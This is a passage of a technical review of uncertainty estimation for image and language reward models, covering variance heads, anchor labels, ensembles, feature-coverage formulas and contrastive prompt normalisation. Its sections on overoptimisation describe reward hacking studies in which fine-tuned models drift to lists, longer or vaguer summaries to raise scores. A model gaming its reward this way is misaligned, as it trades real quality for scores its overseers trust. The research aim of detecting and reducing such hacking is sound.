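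In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy, measured as agreement with people and averaged over four image benchmarks, was 73.5% with the full loss and 68.7% without the regulariser. Two other terms, one that pushes the means at least a minimum distance apart and one that pulls scores towards zero, each added about two points. With the preference loss alone, accuracy was 52.0%, barely above chance. Variance inflation would explain this result, since it nearly stops the means from learning, but they don't report the variances from that run.

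### What comparisons cannot determine

A single comparison constrains only the sum $v_1 + v_2$. Variances of 0.5 and 3.5 give the same probability as 2 and 2, and the loss has the same gradient with respect to each variance. If a network misranks a muddled collage against a plain photograph of a dog, training raises both variances, even though the collage may be the only image that is hard to judge. The network can separate the two variances only across many comparisons. If collages keep appearing in misranked pairs while dog photographs appear mostly in correctly ranked ones, the increases and decreases in the dog photographs' variance cancel, while the increases in the collages' variance accumulate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network can learn a variance for one image only by combining information across comparisons in this way. Rare kinds of image, for which a reliable warning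 would be most useful, appear in the fewest comparisons.

The scale is also undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a language-model paper, shows that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every probit probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the means. A 60% preference could therefore come from a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined variance of 1, or from a gap of 1 with a combined variance of about 16. Labels for that pair can't show whether the two images are nearly equal or one is better but opinions about it vary widely.

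Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add judgements of single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which state whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If a fraction $q_k$ of such judgements put the response above threshold $k$, then $q_k = \Phi((\mu - \tau_k)/s)$, where $s$ is its standard deviation. Writing $z_k$ for $\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, the two equations have one solution:

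$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For images, the thresholds might be "acceptable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If 84% of people call an image acceptable and 50% call it excellent, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the image's mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the figures for another image are 69% and 50%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. If people compared these two images directly, they would choose each one 50% of the time, however many people took part, so the comparison would not reveal the difference in spread. The thresholds also give all prompts a common zero point, which comparisons within a prompt cannot do.

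During training, Fang and colleagues add the loss on these anchor labels to the usual preference loss. In a simulation with known true values, the model with two anchors recovered both mean and variance, while models trained on preferences alone did not. Real preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues made them by scoring each response with another reward model or a language-model judge and cutting the scores at two quantiles. A variance learned from those labels shares the other scorer's blind spots, so if that scorer can't read Ethiopic either, its labels won't show that anything is wrong.

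Some image datasets already contain absolute ratings. For *TryOnReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated pictures of people wearing a chosen garment on three qualities, each from 1 to 5. The reward model has a mean-and-variance output trained with the averaged sigmoid, but it learns the ratings through a separate output. The ratings influence the variance only through features the two outputs share, and at inference the reward uses only the mean.

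Even with perfect anchor labels, the variance would measure how much people's opinions of a response vary, which is what Fang and colleagues intended. Their proof also applies only to prompts and responses within the range of the data.

### What the variance adds in image reward models

The last layers of HPSv3 output a mean and a standard deviation. Ma and colleagues compared HPSv3's loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the same seven-billion-parameter network. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points on the other three test sets. They give a single figure for each result, without error margins, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

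This pattern would make sense if the variance mainly absorbs label noise. Each Pick-a-Pic label is one user's choice, and HPSv3's training data included 350,000 such pairs. For the 652,000 training pairs they had annotated themselves, Ma and colleagues kept only those where the annotators' confidence reached 95%. That filter makes the means easier to learn, but it removes most of the disagreement from over 40% of the training data, leaving little there from which to learn the variance. They then use HPSv3 to select images and fine-tune a generator, but describe no role for the standard deviation in either.

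SpatialScore, a reward model for judging where objects are in a picture, uses HPSv3's Gaussian output design. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, trained it on 80,000 image pairs. In each pair, one image follows the prompt, and the other was made by the same generator from a version of the prompt with one or more positions changed. Human reviewers removed pairs in which the first image failed to match the prompt. SpatialScore picked the correct image in 95.8% of 365 test pairs, compared with 65.2% for HPSv3. Most of that gap probably comes from the training pairs, which were made for this task, so it is weak evidence about the Gaussian output. These pairs also have a right answer, so the variance has little disagreement to reflect.

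SpatialScore's loss, as Tang and colleagues print it, also penalizes variance on every pair, even those ranked wrongly. Training draws one score from each Gaussian and puts the two draws into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, whereas PURM averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Because $-\log\sigma(z)$ is convex, spreading out $z$ around the same mean always increases the average loss. For a wrongly ranked pair with a mean gap of −1, raising the combined variance from 0 to 4 lowers PURM's loss from 1.31 to 1.04, but raises the average loss on sampled scores from 1.31 to 1.64. If the code follows the printed formula, training pushes the variance down and SpatialScore ends up close to an ordinary reward model. GRPO training with SpatialScore then uses only the score.

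SURE-LRM scores half-finished images, in the compressed form (the latent) that diffusion models work on. Its variance has two parts:

$$v = 2t^2 + c + v_{\text{learned}}$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, and $c$ is a small constant. The first part is the same for every image at a given noise level, and the network predicts the last part from the latent, the prompt and the step. Unlike the other image reward models here, SURE-LRM also uses its variance after training, to weight the generator's updates.

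Its predecessor, DiNa-LRM, had only the part that depends on noise. Li and colleagues compared the two on three generator networks, and SURE-LRM's average accuracy was higher by 2.1, 0.5 and 2.3 points. The experiments don't show how much the learned variance contributed to this gain, because SURE-LRM's loss also contains terms for minimum gaps and for pulling scores towards zero. On the first network, removing either of these terms lowered accuracy to about 71.5%, roughly the same as DiNa-LRM's, so the gain also depends on them.

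The learned variance itself provides more direct evidence. SURE-LRM ranked 79.4% of 2,000 pairs correctly. On the half with the lowest learned variance, it ranked 90.1% correctly, which implies 68.7% on the other half. The variance averaged 0.214 on errors and 0.172 on correct rankings, and using it to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.69.

Li and colleagues point out that all these pairs had appeared in training. That makes the test partly circular, since the loss raises the variance on the training pairs that the model ranks wrongly. A fairer test would use new pairs. It would also check whether the variance predicts errors better than the size of the score gap, which any ordinary reward model already provides.

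Li and colleagues also compared the learned variance with how confident people were. The variance averaged 0.237 where human confidence was lowest and 0.067 where confidence was highest, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio between errors and correct rankings was only 1.2. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares two extremes and the second compares broad averages. Still, the variance seems to follow human doubt closely, as one would expect of a quantity that mostly reflects disagreement.

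### Prompts the model has never seen

The main objection to a learned variance is that the loss includes only training pairs. A prompt unlike any of these contributes nothing to the loss, so training never raises the variance for it. The variance the network returns for such a prompt is an extrapolation, just as the mean is. If the network ranked most training pairs of bright, sharp street scenes correctly, it will have learned a low variance for them, and it will assign that low variance to its guess about the spelling on the Ethiopic shop sign. SURE-LRM's regulariser doesn't prevent this, because it only pushes variance down.

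The variance could still rise on unfamiliar prompts by luck, or because a large pretrained network represents strange inputs in a distinctive way. The most direct test of whether it does is on text. Sun and colleagues trained PURM on four public preference datasets, using an eight-billion-parameter language model, and measured its uncertainty on ordinary chat and on five datasets from other areas: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was lower on chat than on the other five. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models and another method that predicts variances each gave similar values across all six.

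At first sight this answers the objection, but Sun and colleagues' measure of uncertainty is not the variance. They use the overlap between two responses' Gaussians, known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

The PURM paper averages the overlap between two responses' reward distributions over all pairs of responses in each dataset. It uses overlap because a response with a wide distribution can still be clearly better or worse than the rest if its mean is far from theirs. But overlap also rises when the means move closer together. With both standard deviations fixed at 1, it is 0.14 when the means are 4 apart and 0.88 when they are 1 apart. If PURM gives most mathematics answers similar scores, its measured uncertainty on mathematics rises even if no variance has changed.

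Most of those pairs also join responses to different prompts, and the comparisons never fixed the prompts' zero points relative to each other. Two sets of answers with the same quality and variances could therefore have different overlaps because of these arbitrary zero points. The experiment shows that PURM's output changes in some way on unfamiliar text, which may be useful, but it is not evidence that the variance grows.

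Sun and colleagues also did not check whether PURM made more mistakes on the five unfamiliar datasets. On RewardBench, a standard test of language reward models, it was right on 96.3% of reasoning pairs, about the same as on ordinary chat, but on only 50.2% of a set of difficult chat pairs. Subject matter alone evidently doesn't predict its errors well. Uncertainty figures for the difficult chat pairs would have been a better test, because the model's accuracy there was about chance.

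PURM's uncertainty does respond to noisy labels. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training preferences, it rose until half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Training with PURM's loss should produce this pattern. But the uncertainty is again measured by the overlap between reward distributions, and reversing half the labels also pulls their means together, so the variance may account for only part of the rise.

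They also fine-tuned a language model using PURM's mean minus ten times the overlap as the reward. At best, its responses beat GPT-4o's in 54.7% of comparisons, compared with 49.1% when training used an ordinary reward model. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as the ordinary model. Penalizing the standard deviation instead of the overlap gave worse results. Part of that difference may be due to scale, since overlap lies between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation has no upper limit, so a given penalty weight acts differently on each.

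For images, neither HPSv3's standard deviation nor SURE-LRM's variance has had a comparable test. Li and colleagues leave calibration under changed conditions to future work. Ma and colleagues warn that their prompts, which follow typical user requests, may miss specialised fields such as medicine, biology and physics. If a reward model's standard deviation reflects how unfamiliar a prompt is, it should be higher for a labelled cross-section of a kidney than for a castle at sunset, but Ma and colleagues report no such comparison.

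## How can a lack of relevant training data be detected?

An ensemble of reward models estimates knowledge uncertainty from the spread of its members' scores for the same image. Another method takes less compute because it uses only one reward model, and measures how well the training examples cover the features that the model computes for the new image. Neither method trains the network to predict a variance. However, the ensemble's members can all give similar wrong scores, and the feature check can misclassify an unfamiliar image as familiar.

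### What disagreement between reward models measures

Suppose two reward models each give the first of two images a 50% chance of being preferred. They agree that the choice is a toss-up, as they should if people split evenly over many similar pairs in the training data. If one model gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is again 50%, but this time the data has left room for opposite conclusions. The standard way to separate these cases, which *RewardUQ* sets out for preferences, divides the variance of the predicted choice into two parts. If $p_k$ is the probability from member $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average over members,

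$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_k}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{label-noise uncertainty}}$$

If two models both output 50%, the total uncertainty is 0.25, and the formula attributes all of it to label noise. If they output 5% and 95%, the total is still 0.25, but about 0.20 is knowledge uncertainty and 0.05 is label noise. This split can be wrong when both models output 50% because they lack relevant training data, since the formula then classifies their knowledge uncertainty as label noise.

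For the score of a single image, the usual measure is the standard deviation across $K$ members:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a mean of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3.

This works only if the members' scores share a scale, and preference training doesn't ensure this. Suppose three members score the same two images for one prompt. The first member gives them 3 and 1, the second 0.5 and −1.5, and the third −2 and −4. All three prefer the first image by 2 points, yet the standard deviation of each image's scores is 2.5. That spread comes entirely from the arbitrary constant that each model adds to its scores for that prompt.

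Eisenstein and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a small loss that centres each pair's scores. *RewardUQ* uses the same loss and notes that developers often overlook it. But the loss acts only on training pairs, so the members' constants can still differ on an unfamiliar prompt. In GRPO, one can instead subtract each member's average score for the group from its individual scores before comparing members. In the example, every member then gives 1 and −1, so the disagreement is zero.

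Reward models from different developers also use different units. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of about 22 from PickScore, 27.5 from HPSv2 and 6.4 from an aesthetic predictor on the same set of images. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over a large reference set roughly corrects for the difference in units, but subtracting an average doesn't. Replacing scores with ranks also corrects for it, but loses the size of the gaps between scores.

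### What has to differ between the members

The simplest way to make the ensemble members differ is to change the random seed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained language model on the same comparisons. Only the initial weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the training data changed between copies.

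Ensemble members with different initial weights can disagree on unfamiliar images because training changes only what affects scores on the training data. Suppose a scoring layer computes $r = a f_1 + b f_2$ from two features, and every training image has the features $(1,0)$. Training determines $a$ but leaves $b$ at its initial value, which differs between members. The members then agree on images at $(1,0)$ and disagree on an image at $(0,1)$. A common form of regularisation removes this disagreement by pulling all weights towards zero, even though no member has been trained on images like the second one. To avoid this, one of the ensembles in *RewardUQ* pulls each member towards its own random initial weights instead.

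Ensemble members can also learn from different data. The bootstrap gives each member a random resample of the training set. Coste and colleagues decided against giving members less data because it raised the members' error on held-out comparisons.

The largest differences come from varying the backbone, the pretrained network underneath the scoring layer. For each task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models from five language models, which they had pretrained from scratch with different seeds. In one test, the largest reward models each chose the best of 64 summaries and gave their own choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave those choices 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Part of the 2.88 is therefore error favoured by the selection, and models with a common backbone share some of that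 error, so an ensemble built on one backbone will understate its uncertainty.

### Measuring coverage in feature space

The last layer of a reward model often computes the score by multiplying a feature vector $f$, a list of numbers that describes the prompt and image, by a vector of learned weights. For a layer of this kind, there is a formula for how much freedom the training data leaves, so nobody has to train several copies:

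$$u(f) = \sqrt{f^\top\Big(\sum_i f_i f_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} f}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector of training example $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that sets the uncertainty when there is no data. The sum measures how much training data lies in each direction of feature space. Taking the inverse makes the uncertainty small in directions with a lot of data.

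With two features, 99 training examples at $(1,0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the matrix and its inverse are

$$\begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.01 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

A new image at $(1,0)$ has $u = \sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, and one at $(0,1)$ has $u = 1$. An image in between, at $(0.6, 0.8)$, has $u = 0.80$. Another 300 examples at $(1,0)$ would halve $u$ there to 0.05 but leave it at 1 at $(0,1)$. Because the formula doesn't include the annotators' choices, $u$ measures missing data and not disagreement among people. It is 0.1 at $(1,0)$ whether the annotators agreed or split evenly.

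When the training data consists of comparisons, *RewardUQ* builds the matrix from the difference between the two images' feature vectors, because the preference loss depends on the difference between their scores. Anything the two images share, such as features that depend only on the prompt, cancels and so never counts as covered by the training data. Suppose the first feature depends only on the prompt and the second on the image, and there are 99 training pairs whose features differ by $(0,1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, an image at $(5,1)$ has an uncertainty of about 5, and so does one at $(5,0)$. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the prompt feature, which adds the same arbitrary constant to both images' scores. Applying the formula to the difference between the two images, $(0,1)$, gives an uncertainty of 0.1. This is the relevant uncertainty for GRPO, which compares images within a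 prompt.

A Gaussian process offers a related estimate based on similarity. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, include it among the ways to estimate a reward's uncertainty before fine-tuning a generator. A function $k$, called a kernel, gives the similarity of two examples, and the uncertainty of a new example $x$ is proportional to

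$$\sqrt{k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)}$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training examples, and $\mathbf{K}$ holds those between the training examples themselves. The first term is the uncertainty without data, and the second is what similar examples remove. With one training example, $k(x,x) = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a new image with a similarity of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.51. At a similarity of 0.1 it is 0.995, almost as if there were no data. If the kernel falls towards zero with distance, the uncertainty always returns to its starting level far from the training examples. Ensembles lack this property, because nothing forces their members to disagree far from the data.

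### When the encoder discards the difference

These formulas depend on the encoder, the part of the reward model that computes the features. Training never required the encoder to distinguish one Ethiopic letter from another, so it might represent the shop sign in the Ethiopic script simply as a sharp street scene with some writing. If that places the picture at $(1,0)$, $u$ is again 0.1, the same as for an image with 99 close matches in the training data, even though the score may be a guess.

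Adding more scoring layers on the same encoder doesn't help, because they all receive the features $(1,0)$, where training has already made their scores agree. A Gaussian process whose kernel uses these features fails in the same way.

The theory behind such estimates excludes this case by assumption. Uehara and colleagues require an estimate that, with high probability, is at least as large as the reward model's error on every valid image. They note that one can construct such an estimate if the set of functions the reward model could learn includes the true reward. When a correct sign and a misspelt one have identical features, no function of those features can score them differently, so the set does not include the true reward.

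It isn't known how often image encoders collapse distinctions like this. In Su and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on positions fell, which suggests that preference training can weaken a distinction the network once made. The experiment doesn't show whether the features lost the information or the scoring layer stopped using it. One could check by comparing the features of two images that differ only in a detail the prompt specifies, such as which object is on top. If the features are almost identical, no estimate computed from them can reveal that one of the images is wrong.

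Developers could take the features from a separate encoder that keeps more detail. The estimate would then show whether an image resembles the training data in that encoder's features. This helps detect gaps in the training data but is only indirect evidence of the reward model's errors.

### Four estimates compared on language models

*RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, compares four ways of estimating uncertainty under one procedure. It tests language reward models only.

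| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | 20 scoring networks with different initial weights | Shared and fixed |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of small trainable additions to the layers | Adapted separately for each member |
| Dropout | 20 passes, each with some features randomly set to zero | One fine-tuned network |
| Bayesian linear layer | The feature formula, using differences within pairs | Shared and fixed |

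LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network. Each method gives a response a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which form an interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$ for a chosen constant $\beta$. A preference counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap.

The main measure rewards confidence in correct rankings and penalises it in wrong ones. If a model ranks $R$ pairs correctly and $W$ wrongly, and is confident on $R_c$ and $W_c$ of them, its ranking score is

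$$\frac{R_c}{R+0.2W} - \frac{W_c}{W+0.2R}$$

A model that ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident on 500 of those and on 50 of its 200 errors, gets a score of 0.46. The score rises to 0.62 for a model that ranks 900 pairs correctly and is confident about all 1,000, even though that model's uncertainty estimate can't distinguish correct rankings from errors. The score therefore depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

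One measure of calibration is the expected calibration error of the predicted preferences. The other uses the upper and lower limits that the intervals imply for each preference, and counts only how far observed frequencies fall outside those limits. Limits of 0% and 100% would always give zero error on this second measure, so a low error means little unless the intervals are also narrow enough to be useful.

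The experiments used three training datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested the models on RewardBench. The Bayesian linear layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on the smallest dataset. The choice of backbone and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a generic language model as the backbone, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the backbone. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

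Calibration differed less between methods. Errors were typically below 10% for predicted preferences and below 4% for the limits, though the ensemble of small networks had much worse limits on a generic backbone with 32 billion parameters.

The methods that depend most on the backbone's features gained most from better features, which fits the concern about encoders but doesn't test for collapse. Reward-model training improved the features for typical comparisons in *RewardUQ*, but preference training made judgements of position worse in Su and colleagues' experiment. For images, a backbone could therefore be better on average and still be worse at flagging an unusual prompt. *RewardUQ* also doesn't separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones or use its uncertainty estimates to train a generator.

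### Do ensembles stop overoptimisation?

Two studies from 2023 tried ensembles of reward models in training language models and came to different conclusions. Coste and colleagues replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of seven billion parameters. They used it to label the comparisons on which much smaller reward models were trained, and later to measure the true quality of the fine-tuned model's answers. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the scores of five reward models by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

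The ensemble's scores were used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Averaging the scores, taking the lowest and penalising variance all raised the gold score over that of a single reward model, by as much as 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not.

In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rewards reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered quality. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did worse.

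The variance between members also worked as a warning signal. With clean labels, it almost tripled during training on the average score, as the answers moved to where the members' scores diverged. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times, compared with about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. However, it started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, because random errors in a limited dataset push each member in a slightly different direction. Disagreement therefore reflects label noise as well as missing data.

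Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a more negative conclusion. When one of their largest reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, that summary beat an unselected one from the same model 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of reward models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% with an ensemble that had different pretraining seeds. A still larger reward model judged the results.

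This benefit was limited for the smallest reward models in reinforcement learning on the same summarisation task. Reducing the KL penalty's weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model. The median of an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds did no better, with the score falling from −0.51 to −1.94. With different pretraining seeds, the score fell from −0.32 to −0.87, so the policy overoptimised even against this ensemble.

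The members of an ensemble can all share the same errors. In one training set, about 8% of the answers were lists, and people chose them no more often than they rejected them. After fine-tuning on the ensemble's average score, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had favoured longer ones only slightly. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The same changes appeared when individual members served as the reward, so comparing the members would not have exposed them.

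The labels probably account for much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues introduced random errors, which contained no pattern for all five members to learn. People's slight preference for longer summaries is a pattern, and every member learned it. The amount of reward hacking found also depends on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues found more when they replaced theirs with a general language model that had not been trained on the same comparisons.

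Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate language reward models with one that had three linear scoring layers on a shared backbone, and found similar gold scores. But its gold model was a larger version of the same pretrained model, so the comparison could have missed errors common to that model family. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers, as one would expect if members need to differ in the backbone. It also describes averaging the weights of several reward models into one model. This may make the score more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but it produces only one score per input, so there is no disagreement to measure.

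### An ensemble of image reward models

Shen and colleagues tested an ensemble of nine public image-scoring models, including ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, on inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture according to a prompt. The models differ in backbone, training data and purpose, so they vary far more than copies of one model trained with different seeds.

For each prompt, a generator made 16 candidate images. Each of the nine models ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average ranks became a training pair. The generator then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, which makes the better image more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward during training. GPT-4 rated the results from 0 to 100.

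| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill are the generators, and BrushBench and EditBench are sets of test images. PickScore worked best for BrushNet and HPSv2 for FLUX.1 Fill. The ensemble never ranked first, but it came close to the best single model in three of the four tests. Its advantage is that developers don't need to know in advance which reward model suits their generator. Training on random pairs changed the ratings by up to 0.4 points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

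Shen and colleagues attribute the ensemble's steadiness to opposing biases. HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, detailed, vivid images and PickScore to dimmer, plainer ones, so averaging their ranks partly cancels both biases. When they trained on more data chosen by HPSv2 alone, scores from several public reward models improved, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. Results held up better when the ensemble chose the data. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, though, and matched volunteers' choices on 86% of 500 pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2, one of the models under test.

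This ensemble averages opinions and makes no use of disagreement. An image that half the models rank first and half rank last gets the same average, 8.5, as one that half rank eighth and half rank ninth. The spread of ranks would distinguish the two, but Shen and colleagues don't use it. (TextNorm, from Kim and colleagues, penalises variance between image reward models, and He and colleagues' GARDO computes a disagreement score.)

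That spread is harder to interpret when the members measure different things. An aesthetic predictor that doesn't take the prompt as input will disagree with a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, even on a familiar request for a red bicycle. More training data of the same kind would not remove this disagreement, so it isn't knowledge uncertainty. Members that have different backbones but are trained to predict the same judgement would give a clearer signal.

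### What a shared blind spot does to disagreement

Write each member's score as the true reward plus two errors:

$$r_k = r^* + b + e_k$$

All members share the error $b$, while $e_k$ is specific to member $k$. Subtracting the members' average removes both $r^*$ and $b$, so their disagreement, measured by the standard deviation, depends only on the individual errors $e_k$, however large $b$ is.

Suppose three ensemble members score a misspelt sign at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and a correct one at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Each scores the misspelt sign 0.5 higher. The standard deviation is 0.1 for both images, so subtracting it from the average score still leaves the misspelt sign ahead. Adding a fourth member that makes the same error would make the ensemble look more trustworthy without making it more accurate. The warped rackets and merged bodies that remained despite all four rewards in Hong and colleagues'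 experiments may be errors of this kind.

Disagreement between ensemble members can also understate their average's error when the members' errors are partly shared. Suppose five members each have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are independent, they disagree by about 1 and their average is off by only about 0.45, so disagreement overstates the average's error. If the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.8, they disagree by only about 0.45, but their average is off by about 0.92. Adding more members would shrink the average's error towards zero in the first case, but only to about 0.89 in the second.

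When an ensemble's members give similar scores, their errors may be small or strongly correlated. Determining which requires evidence beyond the scores, such as human judgements of images for prompts missing from the reward models' training data.

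## Can confidence be read from how scores change when the input is altered?

A cheaper check on a reward model than collecting human judgements is to change the prompt, keep the image and see how far the score moves. If a picture of three dogs gets almost the same score for "three dogs" as for "four dogs", the reward model probably isn't counting them. Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal this if all its members make the same error. Kim and colleagues based TextNorm, which they published with the TIA2 benchmark, on comparisons of this kind. Other researchers have instead estimated the generator's confidence by captioning its images, adding noise to them or examining its probabilities.

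### From contrastive prompts to a reward

TextNorm starts with contrastive prompts, which are close to the original in wording but differ in meaning. Kim and colleagues leave out prompts with less similar wording, which in principle should also be compared, because they expect these to score too low to matter, and they report that this holds in practice. For a simple counting prompt, a rule can substitute other numbers. For a more complex prompt, GPT-4 writes the contrasts, guided by examples of how generators usually fail. The example contrasts for "Four cars on the street" ask for two, three, five and six cars, and those for a sign that says "Diffusion" describe misspelt signs.

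The reward model then scores the same image $y$ under the original prompt $x_0$ and under each of the $m$ contrasts $x_1,\dots,x_m$. A softmax turns these scores into one number:

$$r^X(x_0,y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}$$

The result is close to 1 if the image fits the original prompt much better than any contrast, and it is $1/(m+1)$ if all the scores are equal. The temperature $\tau$ sets how large a gap in scores has to be before it counts. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a reward model scores two images for the prompt "two dogs":

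| | "two dogs" | "three dogs" | "two cats" | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.705 |
| Image B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9995 |

Image A has a higher raw score than image B. But image A would also score well for the prompts "three dogs" and "two cats", so its high score is weak evidence that it shows two dogs. After the softmax, image B scores higher.

The last step combines several reward models. Kim and colleagues used ImageReward and PickScore, applied the softmax to each, and either averaged the two results or subtracted $\lambda$ times their variance from the average. If the results for one image are 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.70 and the variance is 0.04, so with $\lambda = 1$ the reward is 0.66. If both results for another image are 0.68, the variance is zero and the reward is 0.68, which is higher than the first image's reward even though the average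 is lower.

The softmax puts both models' results on a scale from 0 to 1, but they are comparable only with a suitable temperature for each. For one picture and the prompt "a deer and an orange", ImageReward gave 1.750 and PickScore 0.232. Their highest scores for four contrasting prompts, such as "a deer-like orange", were 1.454 and 0.236. With $\tau = 0.1$, the softmax would give 0.95 for ImageReward and 0.22 for PickScore, barely above the 0.20 that five equal scores would give. PickScore needs a much lower temperature because the gaps between its scores are so small.

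### Why contrasts help with counting

The formula also changes what the reward measures. If each score is again the sum of appeal $a(y)$ and match $m(x,y)$, the appeal cancels, as it does in CrossPairs:

$$r^X(x_0,y) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{\,[m(x_j,y) - m(x_0,y)]/\tau}}$$

TextNorm achieves this at scoring time, so the reward model needs no retraining.

If appeal often outweighs the match to the prompt in ordinary scores, TextNorm should help most where those scores are worst. Kim and colleagues' results for individual counting prompts fit this. On prompts for two of an object, the average AUROC over the 25 objects is 0.84 for ImageReward, 0.87 for PickScore and 0.86 for TextNorm, so there is no gain. On prompts for six, the averages are 0.51, 0.59 and 0.76. ImageReward did no better than chance on these prompts, yet the two models' scores evidently contained information about the count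 that became usable once the effect of appeal cancelled out.

Results vary a lot between prompts. On the prompt for six airplanes, TextNorm scored 0.98, compared with 0.14 for ImageReward and 0.33 for PickScore. On the prompt for two dogs, TextNorm scored 0.49, lower than ImageReward (0.98) and PickScore (0.63). Each figure is based on 50 images, and sometimes very few of them are good or very few are bad, so the averages across prompts are more trustworthy.

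TextNorm beat the better of the two human-preference models on all three sets of TIA2 prompts. The gain was larger in average precision over the top five images:

| Measure | Reward | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Better single model | 0.761 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| AUROC | TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |
| Top-five precision | Better single model | 0.779 | 0.711 | 0.848 |
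| Top-five precision | TextNorm | 0.841 | 0.877 | 0.944 |

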